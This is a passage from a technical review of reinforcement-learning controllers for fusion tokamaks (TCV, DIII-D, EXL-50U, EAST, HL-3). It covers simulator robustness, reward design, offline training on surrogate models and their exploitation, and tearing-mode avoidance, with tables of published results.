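The researchers began by modelling the hardware, using TCV data to estimate the sensors' delay and random noise and the power supplies' delay and constant voltage offset. They added a further voltage offset that varied randomly between attempts. The policy also had to act on measurements from the previous step, as it would on the machine.

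They then had the software draw new values for the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and the concentration of its current at the start of each attempt, from ranges based on past experiments. Neither network received these values, so the policy had to produce commands that worked for every combination. The same policy could then hold a plasma as beam heating raised its pressure.

Finally, the team kept the policy away from conditions that FGE represents poorly. The simulation stopped when the plasma entered such a region, and the policy received a large negative reward. The same mechanism enforced operating limits, such as the maximum coil currents. The team also used the reward to deal with a fault in TCV's power supplies, which can stick at zero when a coil current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. They lowered the reward for currents near zero rather than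 modelling the fault in detail. The policy learned to avoid the fault by raising the voltage when a current had to change sign.

Sorokin and colleagues took similar steps for DIII-D, adding random errors of up to 50 volts to the power supplies and noise to the sensors. Their policy issued 1,000 commands a second in training and 4,000 on the machine, with no visible loss of quality. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin and colleagues treat a policy as robust within the range of variation used in training and expect less precise control outside it.

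A policy trained over a wide range of resistances must work for all of them, so it cannot be ideal for any one. This training also helps only with errors that someone thought to include. Some groups instead train in models fitted to past shots, which avoids errors in the simulated physics but leaves the models limited by gaps in the data.

Tracey and colleagues tested how much of their simulated improvement survived on TCV. For the fixed-shape task, the shape errors were:

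| Policy | In simulation | On TCV |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| New training software, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| New training software, strict reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The strict reward halved the simulated error but gave a larger error on the machine. Each policy was run for only one shot, so the difference between the last two could be chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance in the strict-reward shot was near the edge of the training range and that this policy tolerated it less well. The error started small and grew, which fits that explanation. They conclude that reducing the simulated error further would bring little benefit for this task.

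On the snowflake plasma, the stricter reward did reduce the X-point error, from 3.7 centimetres in the 2022 shot to 1.7, though the simulator had predicted 0.3. The 1.7 figure covers only the time before control was lost. The plasma began to oscillate vertically, the active X-point switched back and forth, and the shot ended in a disruption 0.58 seconds after the handover. Degrave and colleagues had already warned that a policy trained to avoid disruptions in simulation may not avoid them on the machine. They recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions.

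### Vertical control on EXL-50U

Xing and colleagues published a narrower application in August 2026. Their policy on EXL-50U controls only the plasma's height, through one coil voltage. This makes it easier to compare the policy with PID and to see which behavior its reward encourages.

The simulator treats the plasma as a rigid body that induces currents in the surrounding metal as it moves. Every 10 milliseconds, it switches to a new linear model calculated from a recorded shot. To check the simulator, the team ran the machine's own PID settings in it and compared the results with two real shots. They had to multiply the simulated position signal by 2.6 for one shot and 2.3 for the other, and add noise, so the simulator is partly fitted to the machine. Without these corrections, the simulated PID controller tended to lose control of the plasma in the second shot, which the real controller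 had kept stable.

Written as a formula, the reward introduced earlier is

r_t = |Z_{t−1}| − |Z_t|

where Z is the distance from the target height. Adding up the rewards over T steps cancels everything except the two ends:

Σ r_t = |Z₀| − |Z_T|

Without discounting, the total reward is 18 for a plasma that starts 20 millimetres off target and finishes 2 millimetres off, whether it returns at once, moves only at the last moment or swings back and forth on the way. Training therefore doesn't favour any of these paths.

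Discounting changes this. If γ^(t−1) multiplies the reward at step t, the sum becomes

|Z₀| − (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) |Z_t| − γ^(T−1) |Z_T|

where the middle sum runs from step 1 to step T − 1. Now every later error carries a penalty, so the policy does best by removing the error early. Take γ = 0.99, the value used on TCV. Correcting the 18 millimetres in the first step earns 18, but making the same correction 100 steps later, after 10 milliseconds, earns only 6.6. The preference for speed therefore comes entirely from γ, and a designer who changes γ to make training easier also changes how urgently the policy acts.

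This reward doesn't penalise control effort, so two policies that produce the same errors earn the same reward, even if one keeps swinging the voltage between −180 and 180 volts. If engineers want gentler commands, they have to add a penalty, for example by subtracting a small multiple of V² from the reward at each step.

The team trained the policy on one shot for 100,000 steps and tested it on the simulated plasma of another. The target height rose by 50 millimetres, stayed there and returned to zero, all within 250 milliseconds. They scored each controller by the time-weighted error, ∫ t|e| dt, which counts late errors more heavily than early ones. The third column converts the score into the constant error that would produce it:

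| Controller | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Equivalent constant error | Voltage (rms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 2.1 mm | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | 31 mm | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral term | 9.20 | 2.9 mm | 36.8 V |
| RL | 14.14 | 4.5 mm | 24.4 V |
| RL with integral term | 3.06 | 1.0 mm | 30.3 V |

The plain RL policy used about a third less voltage than PID but had twice the time-weighted error. Its only input was the present displacement, so it always gives the same voltage for a given position. That makes it a nonlinear version of the proportional term in a PID controller, and a purely proportional controller usually leaves an offset. The reward cannot explain the policy's lower voltage, but the lack of a derivative term may, because derivative terms amplify sensor noise.

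Adding an integral term brought the error below the PID controller's, and the voltage rose to 30.3 volts. Xing and colleagues describe this term as an extra input to the policy, a small correction to its voltage, or both. The same policy followed the target with similar errors on four simulated plasmas, including the one it was trained on.

One weakness of the comparison with PID is that the simulated PID controller's integral action was about 12 times weaker than under the settings that the team describes as the machine's own. Its integral time was 5 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 milliseconds. Stronger integral action might have reduced the late errors on which the RL policy did better, or it might have made the loop oscillate, but the study does not show which.

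On the machine, the policy took over in more than ten discharges and each time kept the plasma stable within its control window. For seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under RL. Average errors were typically 1 to 5 millimetres with both controllers, and the policy used less voltage in all seven.

These takeovers were short and were not a controlled comparison. PID always ran first, so the policy started with a plasma that was already steady, and any change between the two windows could have affected the result. PID's errors in those windows were also small, so the comparison leaves out the plasmas that most need better control on EXL-50U. Those are plasmas with an X-point, in which the PID loop commonly leaves oscillations of about 5 centimetres.

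In one longer run, the policy controlled the plasma from 550 to 750 milliseconds. The plasma stayed close to its target for the first half. Then the plasma current began to ramp down, the plasma drifted, and its oscillations grew. The policy was still issuing commands, but the plasma now responded to them differently. Xing and colleagues expect that control through this phase will need a more robust design or a way to identify the plasma's response during the shot.

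### A heating controller trained in RAPTOR

Magnetic control is fast, and its physics is relatively well understood. Heating control is slower, but the simulator has to predict how heat and current spread through the plasma, and those predictions are less certain. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes a heating-control policy trained in RAPTOR, a fast code for heat and current transport, and then run on DIII-D.

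The policy had to follow a target for normalised pressure, a measure of how much pressure the plasma holds for a given current and magnetic field. It also had to create an internal transport barrier, a layer inside the plasma through which heat escapes slowly. The inputs were the electron temperature profile, the safety factor profile (which describes how tightly the magnetic field lines twist) and the present heating. A first network selected one of three others based on the state of the barrier. The selected network then set the microwave power and the beam power aimed at the centre and away from it.

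The networks took 0.8 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle, so they were fast enough. The system applied fixed actuator limits to every command before it reached the hardware. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues show the policy operating in one plasma shot but give no tracking errors. The experiment therefore shows that a policy trained in a transport code can run a tokamak's heating systems, but not how well it did so.

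### Superconducting tokamaks

Fusion power plants will probably need superconducting coils, which can carry large currents for long periods without wasting power but are harder to use for fast control. On EAST, the coils sit far from the plasma, their voltages are limited, and the double-walled vessel delays their magnetic field. A change in the coils takes more than 20 milliseconds to reach the plasma fully, and the present readings do not show the part of the effect that is still to come.

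Wang and Wang, in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via ISOFLUX Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak*, therefore gave their policy the measurements from the previous 20 milliseconds as well as the current ones. The policy replaced only the PID part of EAST's shape controller. The usual software still reconstructed the plasma, and a separate loop handled fast vertical motion. The policy set the voltages of the shaping coils 1,000 times a second. Its reward, unlike the one for EXL-50U, penalized abrupt changes between successive commands.

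Wang and Wang trained their controller on a simple rigid-plasma model at a current of 250 kiloamperes. In the first experiment on EAST, it took over from PID after three seconds and quickly reduced the errors. But the current in one coil kept rising, and after 2.06 seconds it passed 12.5 kiloamperes and the protection system ended the shot. Wang and Wang had not foreseen this in training. For TCV, by contrast, the training simulation stopped whenever a policy exceeded a coil limit, so the policies learned to stay within the limits.

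The team rescaled the X-point signals and filtered out slow offsets, without retraining the policy. Removing the offsets is the opposite of adding an integral term, and the changes probably stopped the policy from driving the coils harder and harder to correct a small, lasting error. With altered inputs, one shot lasted until the plasma current had fallen to about 75 kiloamperes, when another coil exceeded its limit, and a later shot ran to completion. In that shot, the error in the magnetic field at the X-point was 7.1 milliteslas, up from 2.1 in the first experiment, while the boundary error was almost unchanged at 2.2 centimetres.

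The policy also held a plasma at 350 kiloamperes, well above its training current, but the boundary error rose to 5.2 centimetres. Wang and Wang report better tracking than PID, though their error table contains no PID results. They call the altered inputs a provisional fix.

### A policy tested against changes in the physics

ITER has not yet made a plasma, so its controllers have to begin with simulation. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) trains a policy for a plasma of ITER's size and examines how it would perform if the simulator were wrong, but the policy has not run on any machine.

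Every half second, the controller adjusts the plasma current, beam power and elongation to bring the plasma's stored thermal energy and the safety factor near its edge to their targets. During training, the software made the applied actuator values and several plasma properties drift at random. In tests on 100 pairs of targets, both quantities ended within 5 per cent of target in 85 cases. Most failures occurred when the current and beam power had reached their upper limits.

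Without retraining the policy, Choi and colleagues then replaced the model of heat transport and changed the edge pressure, the density profile and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs. The overall error was 5.3 per cent with one replacement model and 4.3 per cent with another, compared with 3.2 per cent in the original simulator. The policy can tolerate such changes because it responds to the measured energy and safety factor at every step and adjusts the actuators in small increments. If a given beam power heats the plasma less than expected, the measured energy stays low and the policy keeps adding power.

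This resilience depends on accurate measurements. In another test, the team added a constant error to the energy reading while the target was 270 megajoules. The policy adjusted the heating until the reading returned almost to the target. This shows, as Choi and colleagues argue, that the policy uses feedback and has not just memorised settings, but the adjustment also moved the plasma's true energy away from the target. The true energy settled at about 223 megajoules when the reading was 50 megajoules too high, and at about 318 when it was 50 too low. Any controller that relies on a single sensor would have the same problem, and varying the physics during training does not prevent it.

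The simulation also leaves out random measurement noise and the time a real machine's lower-level systems take to change the current and shape. All the results come from a single training run, so they do not show how much the outcome depends on chance in training.

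## Training a controller on data from real experiments

Physics simulators predict a plasma's temperature and rotation much less reliably than its shape. Turbulence carries heat and momentum out of the plasma, and the codes that calculate these losses are slow and often inaccurate. Sonker and colleagues say that physics codes also need a lot of tuning for each tokamak, and that the solvers in these codes can slow down further when a policy in training tries unusual settings. A chemical reactor is also hard to simulate if nobody has measured its reaction rates. Most plants keep records of past operation, though, and a policy can learn from those instead of a simulator.

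### Learning from an archive

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) trains a policy on a fixed set of records, without experimenting on the plant. Model-free methods estimate directly from the records how much reward tends to follow each input. Model-based methods first fit a surrogate model to the records and then use it as a simulator. Each simulated run starts from a state recorded in a past shot, and the surrogate predicts how the plant responds to the policy's inputs.

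Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) argue in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control* that an archive is useful even if it contains no examples of the task being done well, as long as it is varied enough for a network to learn how the plant responds.

### Model exploitation

Training moves a policy towards the inputs that the surrogate predicts will score best. After many thousands of attempts, the policy may settle on inputs that score well only because the surrogate is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

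Suppose a policy can choose among 100 settings. The archive covers 90 of them well. Each of these has a true reward of 10, and the surrogate's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of the other ten has a true reward of only 8, but the archive barely covers them, so the errors have a standard deviation of 3. On average, the highest estimate is 11.2 among the 90 and 12.6 among the ten. The policy will therefore usually pick one of the ten and earn 8, much less than the surrogate predicted.

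One defence is to penalise uncertainty. The policy then trains on

r̂ − λσ

where r̂ is the predicted reward, σ is the surrogate's estimate of its own error, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, the best-looking well-covered setting scores 10.7 and the best-looking poorly covered one 9.6, so the policy makes the right choice. With λ = 0.5 the two almost tie. With a very large λ, the policy avoids everything slightly unfamiliar, including settings that would work better. Char and colleagues left the penalty out of their DIII-D controller partly because they could have tuned it only by testing on the tokamak.

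The penalty also depends on an accurate σ. If the surrogate estimates its error for the ten poor settings as 1 instead of 3, the best-looking of them scores 11.6 and ranks first again. This is a realistic concern because the networks Char and colleagues trained were overconfident on later shots.

Engineers can also keep the policy close to recorded inputs, for example by subtracting a multiple of ‖u − u_rec‖² from its score, where u is the policy's input and u_rec is the input the operators used in a similar state. This discourages untested inputs, but it also limits how far the policy can improve on the operators.

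A third defence is to train the policy on an ensemble of networks, using a different one in each attempt, so that the policy has to do well on average across all of them. If 25 networks made independent errors, averaging would cut the errors to a fifth. The best-looking poor setting would then score about 8.9, and the best-looking good one about 10.2. But averaging does not remove errors that all the networks share.

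Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, compared 13 training methods on DIII-D data. They scored each policy by how closely it followed target rotation profiles in simulations of three shots. The table gives six of the results, with lower errors being better:

| Method | Main defence against exploitation | Tracking error |
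|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ensemble of 25 networks | 29.5 |
| EDAC | Cautious estimates of future reward | 32.1 |
| MOBILE | Penalty for uncertainty | 33.0 |
| Imitation of past inputs | Copies the records | 36.5 |
| TD3+BC | Stays near recorded inputs | 58.7 |
| MOPO | Penalty for uncertainty | 84.6 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Simple imitation beat nine of the 12 RL methods. Sonker and colleagues conclude that penalties made policies too cautious for such a small dataset and complex task. However, MOBILE and MOPO both penalise uncertainty and got very different results, so how a method applies its penalty probably matters a great deal.

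The test also favoured PPO, because the same 25 networks simulated the plasma in both its training and the test, although the test used their average prediction. If all 25 shared an error, a policy that exploited it would have scored well.

### Early tests on DIII-D

Char and colleagues trained a feedback policy with offline reinforcement learning (RL) and ran it on the DIII-D tokamak. They believe it was the first such policy to run on a tokamak. Their surrogate model learned from 15,534 shots recorded over 18 years and predicted the plasma's state in steps of 100 milliseconds. The policy set the total power and torque of DIII-D's eight neutral beams to meet targets for normalised pressure and for the difference in rotation between two magnetic surfaces. This difference may help to keep the plasma stable.

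The team had no second tokamak on which to compare candidate policies, so they trained another set of surrogates on data that included the most recent shots and chose the policy that scored best in those. They also stopped the surrogates from predicting extreme values, because in rare cases the prediction errors grew explosively.

Before testing feedback, the team used the surrogates to choose a fixed power and torque for one shot. The plasma's pressure came very close to its target of 1.75. Its rotation difference stayed below target but was larger than in the reference shot.

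Feedback control was harder. In one shot, the policy raised the beam power to follow a rising pressure target, overshot the last step and began to oscillate, and the shot then ended in a disruption. A software fault that made the beams change power by more than the policy requested may have caused the oscillation. In another shot, the policy failed to track the rotation target reliably. The team expected DIII-D's existing pressure controllers to track more reliably but had no time to test them for comparison.

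Simulations run after the experiment showed another risk. In many of them, the plasma could not reach a pressure of 2.5, but the policy kept adding power to try to reach it. A policy trained only to reduce tracking error does not learn to stop when a target is unreachable, so engineers need to check targets or limit power separately.

Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues extended the approach to the whole rotation profile in a May 2026 study. Their policy controlled gas and microwave heating as well as beam power and torque. To avoid impossible targets, the team trained it only on profiles that the machine had reached in the same experimental session as the simulated shot. An earlier conference abstract, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation and Density Profile Control in Tokamaks*, had reported preliminary results on DIII-D for both rotation and density.

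On DIII-D, the policy responded sensibly when the target rotation fell, reducing the torque slightly and injecting more gas, which slows the plasma because the new particles start with little momentum. The rotation fell but stayed offset from its target by a steady amount. Later, the rotation near the centre jumped for reasons the team could not identify, then returned towards the target without help from the policy.

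The same policy tracked its targets much better in simulation than on the machine. The surrogate had no actuator delays and was trained on smooth profiles reconstructed after each shot, whereas on the machine the policy received noisy real-time estimates from RTCAKENN.

### Giving the policy a memory

In November 2026, Sonker and colleagues published a study that addressed two weaknesses of the May policy. That policy had received only the present measurements as input, and its training measurements had contained too little noise. The new surrogate was again an ensemble of 25 recurrent networks, trained on about 16,000 shots from more than a decade of operation.

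A policy, like a surrogate, benefits from a memory of the shot. A recurrent policy can build its own, but it has to learn what information to keep using only the reward. The surrogate's networks have already learned this by predicting the whole next state at every step, so the team gave the surrogate's memory to the policy.

Running all 25 networks during a shot would be impractical, so the team trained one small "student" network to reproduce the average of their memories. Separately trained networks may store the same information in different places, so averaging is not an obvious choice. Sonker and colleagues justify it by its results. The student explained 64 per cent of the variation in the average memory, but only 1 per cent when it had to reproduce the memory of a randomly chosen network. The memory clearly distinguished the phase in which the plasma current rises from the steady phase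 that follows, but separated different confinement regimes less clearly.

To check for model exploitation, the team built a second surrogate around a transformer, and none of the policies trained in it. They tested each policy on 43 shots in both surrogates. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Rotation, training surrogate | Rotation, second surrogate | Temperature, training surrogate | Temperature, second surrogate |
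|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present measurements only | −383.2 | −371.5 | −183.8 | −265.1 |
| Last ten steps as input | −375.1 | −468.9 | −234.6 | −342.0 |
| Own recurrent memory | −361.8 | −441.0 | −169.0 | −308.4 |
| Time since start as input | −315.6 | −418.0 | −176.5 | −271.0 |
| Surrogate's memory | −298.5 | −344.6 | −148.6 | −249.9 |

The policy with the surrogate's memory did best in every column. In the training surrogate, it reduced the penalty by 22 per cent for rotation and 19 per cent for electron temperature, compared with the policy that used only present measurements. In the second surrogate, the reductions were 7 and 6 per cent, similar in size to the statistical uncertainty. Most of the benefit may therefore depend on the kind of network used as the simulator.

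A policy with its own recurrent memory beat the memoryless policy in the training surrogate but did worse in the second surrogate, probably because it had learned behavior that suited the first and did not transfer. With only the training surrogate, a team would have wrongly concluded that the recurrent policy was better.

### Making training data resemble real-time data

To address the second weakness, the team trained a converter on about 5,000 shots that had both the smooth profiles and the RTCAKENN estimates. The converter uses the smooth profile to predict a mean and a variance for the real-time estimate, and the software draws a random value from that distribution.

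During training, the surrogate still predicts smooth profiles, and the software calculates the reward from them. Only the policy and the student network receive the converted version. The policy therefore learns to act on poor measurements while the training program judges it by good ones. When the team tested policies on converted measurements, the scores were:

| Task and surrogate | Trained without converter | Trained with converter |
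|---|---|---|
| Rotation, training surrogate | −1,032.1 | −405.1 |
| Rotation, second surrogate | −1,544.4 | −482.4 |
| Temperature, training surrogate | −353.4 | −246.9 |
| Temperature, second surrogate | −603.5 | −357.0 |

The converter reduced the penalty by 30 to 69 per cent, far more than the memory did, and the gains were larger in the second surrogate. The first column also shows that the earlier results depended on clean measurements. The policy that scored −298.5 for rotation with clean measurements did more than three times worse with realistic ones, and training with the converter did not fully restore its score.

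These tests are partly circular because the converter supplied the measurements for both training and testing. It explains about 66 per cent of the variation in real RTCAKENN data, so some real errors may differ from those it produces. Sonker and colleagues also gave the policy recorded RTCAKENN data from past shots and found a correlation of 0.97 between the resulting commands and those it chose from converted data. For 83 per cent of the rotation samples and 86 per cent of the temperature samples, the command based on recorded data fell within the range that the converter's random draws produced.

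### Two shots on the machine

The May policy had left a steady offset, so the November reward punished lasting errors more heavily:

R = −‖e_t‖² − 0.2 ‖I_t‖² − 0.1 Δβ²

I_t = 0.9 I_{t−1} + e_t

Here e_t is the difference between the target profile and the measured one, and Δβ is the difference between normalised pressure and its average for the shot. The term I_t is a running sum of errors in which older errors gradually count for less. If the error stays constant at e, I_t grows to 10e and the penalty reaches 21e² per step, whereas an error that lasts a single step adds only about 2e² in total.

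The team tested the final policy in two DIII-D shots, one for each profile. They calculated the errors over the 2.5 seconds from when the policy took over:

| Measure | Rotation | Electron temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Average target | 139.5 km/s | 1.40 keV |
| Root-mean-square error | 27.4 km/s | 0.72 keV |
| Normalised error | 0.196 | 0.518 |
| Average offset | +10.1 km/s | +0.56 keV |

For rotation, the normalised error (the root-mean-square error divided by the average target) was about a fifth. The shot began with a large apparent spike in rotation, which Sonker and colleagues attribute mostly to faulty measurements. In response, the policy cut beam power, overshot, and then used microwave heating to bring the rotation back up. When the target changed, it reduced the power of the beams aimed at the centre and kept the microwaves on.

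The policy controlled temperature poorly. The plasma averaged 0.56 keV above the 1.4 keV target, and this offset accounts for about 60 per cent of the squared error, even though the reward was designed to prevent lasting errors. The temperature was already rising sharply when the policy took over, which made the task harder. The policy's actions were at least in the right direction, since it cut beam power at once and never used the microwaves.

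The team did not run another controller under the same conditions, so the shots do not show whether the memory or the converter helped on the machine. Sonker and colleagues describe the shots as demonstrations and say they would need broader testing to establish performance. They also note that training did not include sensor or actuator failures, which are common on DIII-D.

### Magnetic control on HL-3

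Offline RL can also be useful where a good simulator exists, because a learned surrogate runs faster. The TCV policies took one to three days to train in a physics code. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control*, trained a magnetic policy in 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

HL-3 is a tokamak in Chengdu, China. The team trained the surrogate on 832 HL-3 shots to predict the plasma current, six numbers for shape and position, and the coil currents in steps of 1 millisecond. Errors can build up over hundreds of steps, so the team used scheduled sampling. The network first trained with measured states as input. The team then gradually replaced these with the network's own predictions until, after 300 passes through the data, all the input states were predictions. Scheduled sampling, an ensemble of five networks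 and other changes together cut the average error by at least 59 per cent for every quantity.

The policy set the voltages of 17 coils every millisecond. A separate network estimated the plasma's shape in 0.08 milliseconds. As a safeguard, the software limited each coil's voltage change to 20 volts per millisecond, regardless of the policy's output. During training, the reward also penalized any coil current crossing zero more than once, which the power supplies do not allow.

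In the first series of experiments, the policy took control for up to 100 milliseconds at a time. In one shot, the team gave it targets it had never trained on, lowering the upper and lower triangularity targets by 0.2 each from their training values. Triangularity measures how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is. Within 90 milliseconds, the upper triangularity was 0.131 against a target of 0.128, and the lower was 0.423 against a target of 0.396.

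Disruptions often followed when the conventional controller took over again. Wu and colleagues attribute the disruptions to the conventional system, whose fast vertical control was still under development. Handing control back can therefore be unsafe, because the conventional system has to handle the state and coil voltages that the policy leaves behind.

In a second series, with better vertical control, the same policy ran for 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds without a disruption. It tracked the shape well but left lasting offsets in the plasma's position. HL-3's standard PID system controls only position and current, so feedback control of the shape was a new capability. At the end of one run, the team froze the coil voltages for 30 milliseconds. The plasma began to oscillate, which shows that the policy's feedback had been helping to keep it steady.

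The team also ran the surrogate on the voltages that the policy had used, and the forecast followed similar trends to the measurements. This is a useful check for model exploitation because the voltages came from the policy rather than the archive.

### Learning between shots

Each experiment with a new policy produces data that the archive lacked. If the policy has exploited an error in the surrogate, the shot's data will show the error, and retraining the surrogate on that data can correct it. In the earlier example, one trial of the setting with a predicted reward of 12.6 would show that the actual reward is only 8.

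Wu and colleagues trained a surrogate on shots with plasma currents of 300 to 600 kiloamperes and tested it on 30 shots at 700 kiloamperes. Its forecast for one of these shots was 153 kiloamperes too low. Adding two to four shots at 700 kiloamperes to the training data cut the average error by 90 per cent, and adding six worked nearly as well as adding all 67 available.

ITER will pause for at least 30 minutes between pulses, so a 22-minute training run could in principle fit. But Wu and colleagues tested this on archived shots and did not retrain the policy during their experiments. The 22 minutes also exclude updating the surrogate and checking the result. A retrained policy is a new controller, and successful tests of the previous version do not show that it is safe. At a minimum, it would need an automatic test in separate surrogates, like the one Char and colleagues used to choose their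 policy.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to learn between pulses on SPARC, which is still under construction. It is developing a digital twin, a simulation that it will keep updating with measurements from the machine. Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the twin will let it quickly compare experimental results with simulations. In a separate project, the company and Google DeepMind are using DeepMind's plasma simulator TORAX to look for better ways to run SPARC (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next*).

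In October 2026, the company announced a more specific goal of forecasting a full pulse in under 20 minutes. The twin will combine three physics codes with faster surrogates trained on detailed simulations, according to Antipov (2026) in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками*. After each pulse, it is meant to compare its forecast with the measurements, adjust later forecasts and suggest settings for the next pulse. The partners include four national laboratories, NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and General Atomics.

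The project is part of the second phase of the US government's Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 new awards for that phase. The team will first test its methods on a fusion machine that already runs, so the 20-minute forecast is still a target. As described, the twin would help physicists prepare a pulse but would not control the plasma during it.

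### Learning on the apparatus itself

A policy that trains on the real plant cannot exploit errors in a surrogate model, but it makes its early mistakes on the plant itself. Training this way on a large tokamak would be slow and dangerous. The HL-3 policy needed about 500 simulated attempts. At one pulse every 30 minutes, 500 attempts on ITER would take more than ten days without a break, and many of the early ones could end in disruptions.

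Direct training is more practical where attempts are quick and mistakes do little harm. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning for bluff body active flow control in experiments and simulations*, towed a cylinder through water with two small rotating cylinders behind it. The policy set the small cylinders' speeds of rotation to reduce drag without using too much power, and a bad choice led only to a run with high drag. After tens of automatic runs, the policy was comparable to the best strategy found in a long series of planned experiments.

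Some particle accelerators also tolerate mistakes, because a badly steered low-power beam does little harm and the next attempt soon follows. In *Sample-efficient reinforcement learning for CERN accelerator control*, Kain, Hirlaender and colleagues (2020) used RL to steer beams at two CERN facilities, adjusting up to 16 settings.

At the KARA accelerator in Karlsruhe, Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues (2024) used RL to damp deliberately induced sideways oscillations of the beam. Their policy responded within a few microseconds, and a separate training step improved it using data recorded by the control hardware. The policy performed about as well as the accelerator's commercial feedback system. The DIII-D profile experiments still lack such a comparison.

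## Predicting an instability and acting before it starts

The controllers described so far correct errors that sensors can already detect. For some plasma instabilities that is too late, so the controller has to act on a forecast. On DIII-D, researchers have tried this mainly with tearing modes.

### Why tearing modes are hard to stop

Magnetic field lines in a tokamak wind around nested surfaces, and heat moves quickly along the lines but slowly from one surface to the next. The safety factor q is the number of trips a line makes the long way around the ring for each trip the short way. Where q is a simple ratio such as 2, the lines close on themselves. Because the plasma has some electrical resistance, lines there can break and reconnect into closed structures called magnetic islands. Heat crosses an island quickly, so the plasma loses pressure.

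Once an island is large enough, it sustains its own growth. It flattens the pressure gradient that drives part of the plasma's current, and the local loss of current widens the island further. Very small islands die away, so growth usually needs a "seed" from another brief instability. As a rotating island grows, it can slow down and lock in place relative to the wall. It then grows faster, and overlapping islands can destroy the nested surfaces and cause a disruption. *A review of machine learning-driven studies of tearing modes* (Benjamin, Rea and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18 per cent of DIII-D disruptions begin with locked tearing modes.

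Microwaves can shrink an island by replacing the current it has lost. But an island at q = 2 is hard to suppress once it has formed, and the plasma performs poorly while it lasts. In the baseline scenario, ITER's planned main operating mode, the q = 2 surface lies close to the wall and the plasma rotates slowly, so islands there lock easily, often before the microwaves can suppress them. Operators could instead aim microwaves at q = 2 throughout the shot, but Rothstein, Farre Kaga and colleagues point out in *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D* that this uses more power than necessary and leaves less for other tasks.

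Acting only when the risk is high would save power, but there is a limit to how well anyone can predict when the mode will start. *The root cause of disruptive NTMs and paths to stable operation* (Bardoczi, Richner and colleagues, 2024) studied 144 DIII-D shots in the ITER baseline scenario. In each half-second, roughly the same fraction of the shots still free of the mode developed it, as in radioactive decay. Most onsets came when the plasma at q = 1 and at q = 2 rotated at nearly the same speed, which lets one disturbance seed another.

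With a constant onset rate λ, the chance of a tearing mode within the next h seconds is

1 − exp(−λh)

If λ is 0.4 per second, the chance of an instability starting within half a second is 18 per cent. Even if a model estimated that risk perfectly, no instability would start in that half-second about four times out of five. A model can learn which plasmas are vulnerable, but it may be unable to predict when the seed will arrive.

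### A policy that trades pressure against risk

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to raise the plasma's pressure while keeping the predicted risk of a tearing instability low. They first trained a network on DIII-D records to predict, 25 milliseconds ahead, the normalised pressure β and the "tearability" T, a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a tearing mode. They then used this network as the simulator for reinforcement learning.

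The policy received five plasma profiles (electron density, electron temperature, rotation, safety factor and pressure) and set the total beam power and the plasma's upper triangularity. Existing software turned these settings into commands for individual beams and coils. The team kept the safety factor near the plasma's edge at about 3 and the beam torque low, to stay close to ITER's baseline conditions.

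The reward was

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where k is a threshold chosen before training. With k = 0.5 and β = 2, a tearability of 0.49 earns 2, while 0.51 earns −0.01. The policy therefore has a strong reason to stay below the threshold but no reason to leave a margin. That matters because the inputs are uncertain. When the team changed the measured density by 10 per cent, tearability changed by about 20 per cent on average, which is enough to carry a plasma from just below the threshold to well above it.

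Cutting the beam power is not always the right response, since in some plasmas a lower pressure makes tearing more likely. An earlier DIII-D controller adjusted only the beam power, raising or lowering it according to a risk score. Seo and colleagues argue that a policy with two actuators can find a safer route and reach higher performance. They also worked at a lower edge safety factor, which makes tearing more likely but raises the fusion gain, the ratio of fusion power to heating power. The gain scales roughly as β divided by the square of the edge safety factor, so lowering that factor from 4 to 3 raises the gain by 78 per cent at the same β.

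The main shots were:

| Control | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Target β of 1.7 | Stable |
| Conventional | Target β of 2.3 | Tearing mode at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Learned policy | k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| Learned policy | k = 0.5 | Reached the planned end of the steady phase |
| Learned policy | k = 0.7 | Reached the planned end, with T near 0.7 after 3.5 s |

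The policy with k = 0.5 also achieved a higher total pressure over the shot than the stable conventional shot. The most cautious policy failed to prevent a disruption. Its predictor gave about 300 milliseconds' warning, but the beam power was already at the minimum the team had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. The training had not included this limit, just as the training for EAST had left out a limit on coil current.

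In another shot, the team added microwave heating, and control of the plasma current failed for reasons unrelated to the policy. Tearability briefly crossed the threshold before the policy brought it back down, although the plasma later disrupted because its current was too low. Seo and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness, but the evidence is weak because the fault also raised the edge safety factor from 3 to 4, which by itself makes tearing less likely.

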